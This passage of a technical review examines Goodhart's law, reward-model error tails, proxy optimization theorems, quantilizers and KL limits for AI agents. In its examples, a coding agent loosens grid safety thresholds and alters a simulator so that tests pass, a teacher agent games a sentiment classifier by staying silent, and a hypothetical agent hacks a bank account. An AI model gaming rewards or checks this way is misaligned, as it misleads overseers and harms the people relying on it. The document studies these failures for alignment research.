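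Bounding the score is the obvious fix, but it limits only how well a disaster can score, not how much harm it does. A trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that when true value has a long tail and the score does not, the error inherits the tail of true value.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B with Starling. Pythia's scores on random sequences and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random sequences were heavy-tailed.

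Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the average Llama text, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35 nats. By the conversion in the first section, keeping only the top one in 600,000 of Llama's own outputs would result in the same divergence. The search did not find the exploit that the theorem describes, which gains a lot of score with little divergence.

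This is decent evidence about two small models, but it is about their scores, and the theorems are about the errors. The errors could in principle be heavy-tailed when the scores are not, if extreme errors and extreme true values cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. They expect heavier tails once rewards come from real-world outcomes. In the earlier post's example, the best policy for an agent trained to maximize expected wealth might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show more than $10^{100}$ dollars.

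### Errors that depend on true value

The measurements leave a puzzle. Light-tailed, independent error should never cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in language models. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value. (They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones.)

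There are good reasons to expect dependence. A critical review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example of extremal Goodhart, described in the previous section. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well can still misjudge one written to manipulate the reader. The reviewer does not expect this effect to look anything like independent noise.

Once the error can depend on $V$, light tails no longer guarantee that stronger selection keeps raising true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for ordinary options, those with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Strong selection mostly picks ordinary options, even though the evaluator is unbiased and scores exceptional options exactly, because an ordinary option with a lucky error reaches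 a score of 10 far more often than a true value of 10 occurs. The paper gives the limit of expected true value as 0. It should be 1, because with normal errors the ordinary options that reach very high scores are mostly those with true values near 1. Either way, expected true value stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if every option had the same noise.

Dependence can also make selection harmful without limit. With normal distributions that would be easy to notice. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, expected true value above a high threshold $m$ is about

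$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(V) + c}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(X) + 2c}\; m.$$

The slope is negative only if $c < -\mathrm{var}(V)$. In that case, score and true value are already negatively correlated among ordinary options, and any reasonable test would reveal that correlation.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case that such a test would miss. At every level of true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so the overall correlation can be as close to 1 as you like. Only the error's tail changes, growing thicker as true value falls. As selection gets stronger, more of the selected options are terrible, and their expected true value goes to minus infinity. This is much closer to the original worry than anything independent noise can produce. But it assumes that the worst options have the thickest error tails, and the theorem gives no reason to think real value models are like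 this.

They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly its content shapes users' tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any candidate was 56,539. The error came from the designers' underestimate, with no random noise added to the scores.

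### Back to average

"Catastrophic Goodhart" is a misleading name for the independent case. When the error is independent of true value, a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold, so selection can never do worse on average than picking at random. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this is only "where we started from", and that an AI company might read the theorem as proof that it can do no harm. A coauthor of the post replied that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The coauthor conceded that worse-than-average results require the error to depend on true value, and called extremal Goodhart more important overall.

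It also argues that the average may itself be terrible. A chatbot that returns to the average behaves as it did before optimization, which is disappointing. But a random action by a system powerful enough to remake the world might leave the world in a random state. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the average of the base distribution could lie near baseline value or near orthogonal value. Which one depends on what the system would do without optimization, not on the tail of the error.

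### An argument for limiting optimization

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025, revised 2026) uses the tail theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, either by stopping training early or by restricting model capacity. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what developers want, so some discrepancy always remains. Whether that discrepancy becomes harmful depends on its tail, which nobody can determine because nobody can write down the true goal. Developers therefore cannot know in advance how much optimization is too much, and Maier and colleagues expect that going too far would cause an irreversible loss of control.

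The theorems support part of this. A high correlation on ordinary options doesn't show how the tails behave, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating it as strong evidence of safety. But Maier and colleagues also call the harmful regime "a plausible default" and claim that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true goal. That claim is false. In the paper they cite for it, an exponential error has a thicker tail than a goal confined between 0 and 1, yet it leads to a plateau. In the table above, normal error has a thicker tail than a true value that is always either 0 or 1, yet selection kept helping.

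They acknowledge that the results cover only particular families of distributions, but they do not discuss the measurements by Kwa and colleagues. Such evidence could suggest that one regime is more likely than another, though those measurements do not determine the shape of the error distribution's tail. Uncertainty about the tail calls for caution, but it does not mean the worst case is likely.

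Choosing a limit also requires locating the breaking point. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the limit lies below it or how much useful optimization the limit gives up. Where mistakes are reversible, developers can search a little harder, check the results with an evaluator that the search did not use, and stop when true value starts to fall. The case for a limit fixed in advance therefore depends mostly on the claim that the first serious failure would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues take that claim from separate arguments about AI systems seeking power and resisting correction.

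## How accurate a value model must be under unlimited optimization

A limit on optimization costs little to give up if the value model is accurate enough, so the required accuracy matters. For an agent that always takes the top-scoring option, the answer depends on where the accuracy holds. Suppose $U$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V$ on every option the agent can reach. Let $\hat{x}$ be the option with the highest score and $x^*$ the one with the highest true value. Then

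$$V(x^*) - V(\hat{x}) = [V(x^*) - U(x^*)] + [U(x^*) - U(\hat{x})] + [U(\hat{x}) - V(\hat{x})] \le \varepsilon + 0 + \varepsilon.$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no option scores higher than $\hat{x}$. Unlimited search therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value, regardless of the number of options or the pattern of the errors.

The guarantee holds under a weaker assumption than the proof makes. The value model must not overrate any option by more than $\varepsilon$, but underrating matters only at $x^*$, so the model could underrate every other option, including all the disasters, by any amount.

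A bound on average error gives no such guarantee. If the average size of the error under the base distribution is $\delta$, an option with base probability $p$ can have an error as large as $\delta/p$. In the first section's example with 10,000 options, the average error was about 0.01, which allowed an error of about 100 on the disastrous option. Testing on samples can estimate the average error, but it cannot bound the error on every option without further assumptions about the untested options.

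### One wrong score is enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict a test must be to exclude every catastrophic value model. They call a value model catastrophic if enough optimization for it lowers expected true value to that of the worst available option, regardless of the starting distribution and search method. This definition differs from the one in the first section because the worst option might be only mildly bad.

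In the simplest version, there are $N$ options, and a value model passes the test if it disagrees with true value on at most a fraction $d$ of them. If no option has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic model can pass exactly when $d \ge 1/N$. One such model matches the true values except that it gives the worst option a score of 1. If $d < 1/N$, the test allows no disagreement, so only the true values pass.

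In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains arrive together. People want both trains to go straight on. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two cause a crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | True value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

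A model that is wrong about one option in four is hardly accurate, but a single wrong score becomes a much smaller fraction of the total as the junction grows. Twenty switches have about a million settings and a hundred have about $10^{30}$, and one wrong score is still enough to mislead an unlimited optimizer. Random testing is a poor way to rule out such an error. If there are $N$ settings, a tester needs about $3N$ random checks without a mistake to be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below $1/N$, which is more work than checking every setting once.

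The requirement looks looser if some options are perfect. A catastrophic model then has to underrate every perfect option as well as overrate the worst one, so if there are n perfect options, it must be wrong about at least n + 1. (This result assumes that the options have at least three different true values.) But the requirement looks looser partly because of how "catastrophic" is defined. If two straight trains had a true value of 1, a single wrong score would be enough to tie that setting with the crash. An agent that broke the tie at random would crash the trains half the time, yet its value model would not count as catastrophic, because some methods of search would choose the safe setting. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that models outside their definition can still do harm.

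They prove a stronger result for options that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. A value model passes if a random test has a probability below $d$ of finding an error larger than $\alpha$. However small $\alpha$ and $d$ are, some catastrophic model passes. One such model is the true value function with its highest and lowest values trimmed by at most $\alpha/2$, so that no option scores 1, and with two spikes added. One spike rises to 1 at the worst option, and the other drops to 0 elsewhere so that the scores still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. If the spikes are thin enough, random tests almost never hit them, but a strong enough search ends at the worst option. Checking the worst option every time would not help much, because the spike could be right beside it, where true value is nearly as low.

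In one dimension, limiting how quickly scores can change between similar options can exclude such spikes. With evenly spread tests and $d = 0.001$, the score has to climb from near 0 to 1 over a distance of less than 0.001, which is steep enough for a limit to rule out. But in a 100-dimensional cube, a ball whose radius is half the cube's side fills only about $2 \times 10^{-70}$ of the volume, so random testing would miss a bump gentle enough to satisfy the limit as easily as it would miss a thin spike.

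All this shows that catastrophic models exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not that training produces them. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural models to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Estimating how likely a catastrophic model is would require a probability distribution over the value models that training might produce. A distribution that favours simple functions is an obvious candidate, but simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, and that choice can make the probability as large or small as you like. The spiked function only partly answers Grace's request for a concrete example, because although it is disastrous and agrees with true value on nearly all tests, nobody has shown that training would produce it.

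### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

Another way to test a value model is to check that it responds to everything that matters. Cross and colleagues treat true value as a function that rises with each of several attributes, such as happiness. A value model passes if it also rises with each of them. Maximizing such a model always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of options where raising one attribute means lowering another. But every point on the frontier, including the one with the lowest true value, maximizes some model that passes.

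In one example, an agent runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. The agent's score rises with both attributes, but it can still be highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

The test places no limit on how wrong the trade-offs can be, so the result does not show that slightly wrong trade-offs are dangerous. Suppose two attributes $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. Let true value be $1.01a + b$ and the score be $a + 1.01b$. The agent chooses $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which eliminates one attribute, but true value falls only from its maximum of 1.01 to 1. The error never exceeds 0.01 on any option, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound already limits the loss to 0.02. A large loss on the frontier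 requires trade-offs that are badly wrong somewhere.

The worst possible outcome is rarer still in this setting. It requires an option that has the lowest true value but is neither better nor worse than any other option on all attributes at once. Cross and colleagues give the example of a region shaped like a tilted rhombus, but concede that such shapes are not very natural.

### Attributes left out of the proxy

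*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of the attributes that determine true value. True value rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. If the search settles on a final option, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that raises its score.

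They illustrate the model with a recommender system. True value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The agent maximizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True value is then 16. If the agent uses up the spare resources and then gradually shifts the rest to revenue and engagement, true value rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still increase, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. True value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

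The damage stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It shows that optimization will eventually push true value below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that, for any level of true value, the options above that level that fit within the available resources form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed those resources or make the world bad. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements usually have this effect.

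Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, true value is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$. Neither can be negative, and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at $x = y = 3$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at $x = y = 2$. In the second case, optimizing the proxy is better than doing nothing, even though the condition holds. The condition also excludes any true value function with a lower limit, but proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

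He suggests a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds when the proxy omits an attribute that is above its minimum today, and reducing that attribute to its minimum would leave the world worse off than today no matter what else improved. This might be true of a university department that maximizes its publication count, if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing its present research. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy always leaves the world worse off than it was at the start. This follows almost immediately from the result that omitted attributes fall to their minimum, so the argument depends mostly on whether the condition holds in a given case. The condition also doesn't determine whether the loss is small or catastrophic.

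Neth points out that the model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes. A proxy could instead use every attribute in a simplified formula, such as an unweighted sum when some attributes matter more. Or it could measure something people do not value but that usually accompanies what they do value. He shows in an appendix that relaxing the assumptions brings in this last kind of proxy. Cross and colleagues consider the simplified formula, where the proxy gets the trade-offs wrong. This case is probably closer to a learned reward model, which responds to many features and weights some of them badly. Leaving out a whole attribute is a large error, an objection Grace made to Yudkowsky's examples, so the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is weak evidence about small errors.

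They also examine two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most value. This works for small steps if the agent never wastes resources. If it might, only switching the agent off at once guarantees against a loss. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome if people always choose the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, when people used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure. He suggests stopping whenever things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. That requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, and a system that people can still switch off.

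### A small reward for a means to an end

Errors that are tiny at each moment can add up. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. They construct a simple environment in which even slightly mixing the two produces behaviour that scores very badly by the true reward.

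A small example with a key and a door shows how this can happen. An agent holds a key. It can open a door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or it can keep holding the key, which is worth nothing. The learned reward function is right about the door but gives 0.002 for each step with the key in hand. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, holding the key forever is worth

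$$\frac{0.002}{1 - 0.999} = 2,$$

twice as much as opening the door. Waiting a while before opening it is worth less than 2, so the agent never opens it. Its true return is 0 instead of 1.

The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but $\varepsilon$ has to be the error on a whole plan. The reward for a single step is wrong by at most 0.002, while the total for "hold the key forever" is wrong by 2. The harm therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. The reward function that is ruinous for the more patient agent is harmless with a discount factor of 0.99, because holding the key is then worth only 0.2 and the agent opens the door at once.

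Human comparisons could easily produce this kind of error. Someone who watches two short clips may prefer the one in which the agent picks up the key because they expect it to open the door afterwards. Their choice reflects that expectation as well as a goal, and a reward model trained on it may attach the value to the key. Marklund and colleagues discuss how a common approach to reward learning leads to this confusion.

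### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also ask how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain. They consider an agent that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Designers fix the objective $U$ in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could patch this flaw, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

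The theorem uses mutual information, $I(V;U)$, which measures in bits how much the objective reveals about true value. Designers who send the agent a message of $k$ bits cannot convey more than $k$ bits of it. If expected true value is to reach a safety threshold $v$, then under the theorem's assumptions

$$I(V;U) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(w)\big).$$

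$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The quantity $w$ is what an agent gets on average by optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about. The quantity $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the easiest outcome, averaged over the environments that the designers consider possible.

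A special case in the paper shows why attainability appears in the formula. In this case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes fall at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups. The environment makes exactly one group attainable, but the designers do not know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so a safe objective must give the top score to a safe outcome in most groups. What the designers specify about one group gives no information about the others, so in effect they need a plan for every group.

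Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want a safe result half the time. In the special case, this takes at least 4 bits per group. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, though it is an ordinary amount of data.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for a coding agent. They say that describing one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's figure is the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each record is. For the calculation above to require a terabyte per group, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in $2^{10^{13}}$. They could be that rare if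 the outcomes include every possible string of data, since almost all such strings are gibberish. But most of the bits would then distinguish sensible records from gibberish, which has little to do with what people want.

### What the independence assumption contributes

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. The result depends heavily on this assumption. An objective cannot contain more information about true value than true value itself contains, and assuming independent values for a vast number of outcomes makes true value extremely complex by stipulation. If true value instead depended on 1,000 attributes, each with a 20-bit weight, 20,000 bits would specify it exactly. An agent with those bits could optimize without limit and lose nothing, however many outcomes there were and however hard each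 was to attain.

Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem that relaxes the assumption. They group outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true value, but different cells are still independent. The bound keeps its form, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ now refers to the easiest cell to attain, and an agent attains a cell by bringing about any outcome in it. They argue that this may not help much, because a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in the cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

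That extra assumption matters as much as the original one. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability one in a billion, as before, but independently of the others in its cell. A cell with 10 billion outcomes is then attainable with a probability of about 99.995%, and the minimum falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. "The grid runs all year without a blackout" looks like such a cell. An enormous number of detailed histories fit that description, and a capable operator could bring about one of them in almost any realistic environment. The paper's conclusion still holds under this relaxation only if categories this broad are usually out of reach or do not have roughly uniform value. The second possibility is serious because an agent could prevent blackouts by disconnecting half the customers.

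The theorem also assumes that the objective carries no information about the environment beyond what true value reveals. Real designers know much about where their system will operate, so they do not have to plan for every environment. They could also correct the objective after the agent has learned which outcomes are attainable. In the special case, they would then need to identify a safe outcome in only one group. Marklund and colleagues restrict their result to objectives fixed in advance and suggest learning from people during operation as a possible remedy.

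The conclusion that a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information therefore depends mostly on the independence assumption. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that a fixed objective is unsafe under unlimited optimization if human values have too little structure for a learner to generalize from familiar outcomes to the ones a strong agent can reach. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about whether human values have enough structure for this, and the theorem does not settle the question.

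### Goldilocks' Law

The last theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns agents that optimize less. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or about true value. It then shifts probability towards policies with higher expected scores, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting distribution. For any number of bits above zero, some objective containing at most that many bits lets the agent do better than it did at the start, at some level of optimization pressure. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

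The proof uses the objective $U = \eta V + \text{noise}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number and the noise is independent of true value. As optimization pressure rises from zero, expected true value first increases at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. A little optimization helps because even a very noisy objective is slightly more likely to favour a better policy than a worse one. If the objective also has too few bits to be safe under unlimited optimization, true value must fall below the safety threshold as pressure keeps rising. Some intermediate level of pressure is then better than either zero or unlimited pressure, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law.

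The theorem applies to an objective chosen so that slight optimization helps. A different objective with the same number of bits could favour worse policies from the start, so even slight optimization would do harm. The gain may also be very small, because fewer bits require a smaller $\eta$. The proof covers only optimization pressure near zero, so it gives no estimate of how much optimization is best.

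## What the theory of limited optimization guarantees

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 paper, comes with a more practical theorem than Goldilocks' Law, which doesn't specify how much optimization to choose. Designers pick an amount, and the theorem gives an upper bound on the extra harm that amount can do.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $Q$ of options, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the options by the value model's score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Setting $q = 1$ gives pure imitation, while a $q$ close to zero gives the highest-scoring option that the base distribution allows (Carey, 2019, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*).

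### The bound

Let $P$ be the quantilizer's distribution. An option inside the top fraction has probability $Q(x)/q$ and an option outside it has none. If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left, which is at most $Q(x)/q$. So no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, and for any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c].$$

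The proof assumes nothing about the value model, so the bound would hold even if an enemy had written the model. The bound also holds if nobody knows what the cost is.

If one base action in a million is disastrous and $q = 0.01$, the risk is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if the value model ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%, and it is zero if the model ranks them all lower.

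In the first section's example with 10,000 options, the disaster does rank first. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks it once in 1,000 choices and gets an average true value of 0.85. With $q = 0.01$ the average falls to about −0.01, and with $q = 0.001$ to −9.1. The best setting is about $q = 0.14$, but the designers would have to know how common and how bad the disaster is to find it.

A similar bound holds for best-of-n. An option can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ draws, which has probability at most $n\,Q(x)$, so $n$ takes the place of $1/q$. A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. A 0.01-quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by at most 4.6 nats, but other policies within that limit can cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time. The divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can use the whole allowance to make one option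 much more likely.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when hidden costs could fall anywhere. If a strategy gives some option more than $1/q$ times its base probability, all of the cost might fall on that option. Carey notes that this rules out a common compromise, in which an agent picks the single option with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. When options vary continuously, any single option can have a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

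The bound does need the cost to be non-negative, which fails if the value model underrates some options. Hidden benefits can then mask hidden harms in the average. Suppose $V - U$ averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution and never exceeds $b$. Carey shows that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With $q = 0.01$, $b = 1$ and errors that average zero, true value could still fall 99 points short of the score. If $b$ has no limit, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

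### Satisficing

Satisficing, an older way to stop short of the maximum, means accepting any option whose expected score reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips. It stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, whereas a maximizer with a capped score might count them again and again.

The definition doesn't specify which acceptable option the satisficer takes. Armstrong worries that the satisficer will become a maximizer, even without any particular desire to do so. Building a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible also brings the expected number above nine, and such a plan may be easy to find.

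MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer would be bizarre under its base distribution. If one base action in a million amounts to building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one each time it chooses. This depends on the base rate being low, which may not hold if the base distribution is modeled on human behavior, since some people build optimizers as their job.

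A satisficer that draws from the base distribution until an option reaches its required level is a quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the share of base options that reach that level. Designers who set the level without knowing that share don't know what bound they have.

### Repeated choices and unsafe base distributions

The bound covers a single choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. With choices drawn from the base distribution, it would be about 1%, so the risk is still less than 100 times as high.

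Disasters that take several steps are a more serious problem. Suppose a disaster requires a sequence of three particular actions, each with a 1% probability under the base distribution. The full sequence has a base probability of one in a million. But a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each action separately will carry out all three for certain if the value model ranks each one first. Over $T$ separate choices, the quantilizer can multiply a sequence's base probability by up to $(1/q)^T$. Here that factor is a million, so the upper bound on the disaster's probability is 1, which guarantees nothing. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

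Quantilizing over whole plans brings the factor back to $1/q$ but reduces performance. The best of 100 ordinary plans for a year's work is much less optimized than a year in which every decision was the best of 100.

Sampling a complete plan at once is also impractical. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests building the plan one action at a time, drawing each action from the quantilized distribution over whole plans, given the actions already chosen. In principle this gives the same distribution over plans as sampling them whole, but the agent has to know what share of the plans starting with each first action would be in the top fraction. A commenter on Gillen's post doubts that plans can often be broken down so neatly.

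The guarantee is also only relative to the base distribution. If 1% of base actions are disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose a disaster every time. This makes a uniform distribution over everything a powerful system could do a poor choice of base. Turner's theorems about power-seeking, in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, cover quantilizers with a uniform base. Human actions are a more promising base, but people's behaviour in ordinary jobs is weak evidence about what they would do with the abilities of an advanced AI.

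The agent also has only a learned imitation of the human distribution. If the imitation gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that no person would do, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it 10% of the time.

### KL limits to an imitation of humans

Errors in the imitation weaken a KL limit even more. If people never take some action, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite divergence from them, so a finite limit excludes it. But engineers measure the divergence from a model that imitates people, and if that model wrongly gives the action some probability, a finite limit can allow it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a limit cannot reliably control an advanced agent.

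Training an imitator keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small. This penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to many such actions, because it can't be sure that people would never take them. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but can still have infinite divergence from people.

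The paper's main theorem applies to an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable model of the data and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the model's program in bits. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that they will pursue near-maximal reward.

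Data from before the event can't distinguish the two programs, so if the longer one needs $\Delta$ extra bits, it keeps a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ relative to the shorter one. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to pursuing reward, and its divergence over the rest of its life will be at most about $\Delta$ bits. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function and a search for a good policy, all of which can be short. It also has to include one number for the search, and the length of that number is harder to judge.

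More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantilizer over whole plans is much less exposed to this problem. Suppose the imitator gives the switch a probability of $2^{-50}$. An agent with a KL limit of 35 nats can make the switch with certainty, but a 0.01-quantilizer makes it with a probability of at most about 1 in 11 trillion.

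Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base policy. The agent's total divergence from this base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

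With 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the base model itself assigned high probability to more silence, so the agent could stay silent with little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the unoptimized teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

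This supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are themselves simple. The behaviour observed, a teacher staying silent, is also much less serious than a catastrophe.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of people gives it. If the true model is one of the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Limiting the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as setting the same limit on its divergence from people. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. An earlier theorem shows that the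 sum of the cubes of these probabilities of asking is finite over all time, so the requests become rare.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Choosing for the worst case

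Pessimism can apply to values as well. Let $S$ be a set of value functions that might be correct, and let the agent choose the option $\hat{x}$ whose lowest score across $S$ is highest. If true value $V$ belongs to $S$, then for any default option $x_0$, such as doing nothing,

$$V(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \min_{U \in S} U(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \min_{U \in S} U(x_0).$$

If every function in $S$ gives the default a score of zero, the agent cannot do worse than zero however hard it searches. This guarantee is stronger than the quantilizer's, but it fails if $V$ is not in $S$. A very wide $S$ is more likely to include $V$ but leaves the agent useless, because every option except the default will score below zero on some function in the set.

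Inverse reward design, a 2017 method from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, derives the set of plausible value functions from the reward function that the designers wrote, treating it as evidence of what they wanted in the environments they had in mind. Designers who write rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt may never have thought about lava. If so, their reward function is no evidence about lava, so the set includes value functions under which lava is ruinous, and a worst-case planner avoids it. This works only if the robot can perceive a difference between lava and dirt, since otherwise no function in the set can assign them different values.

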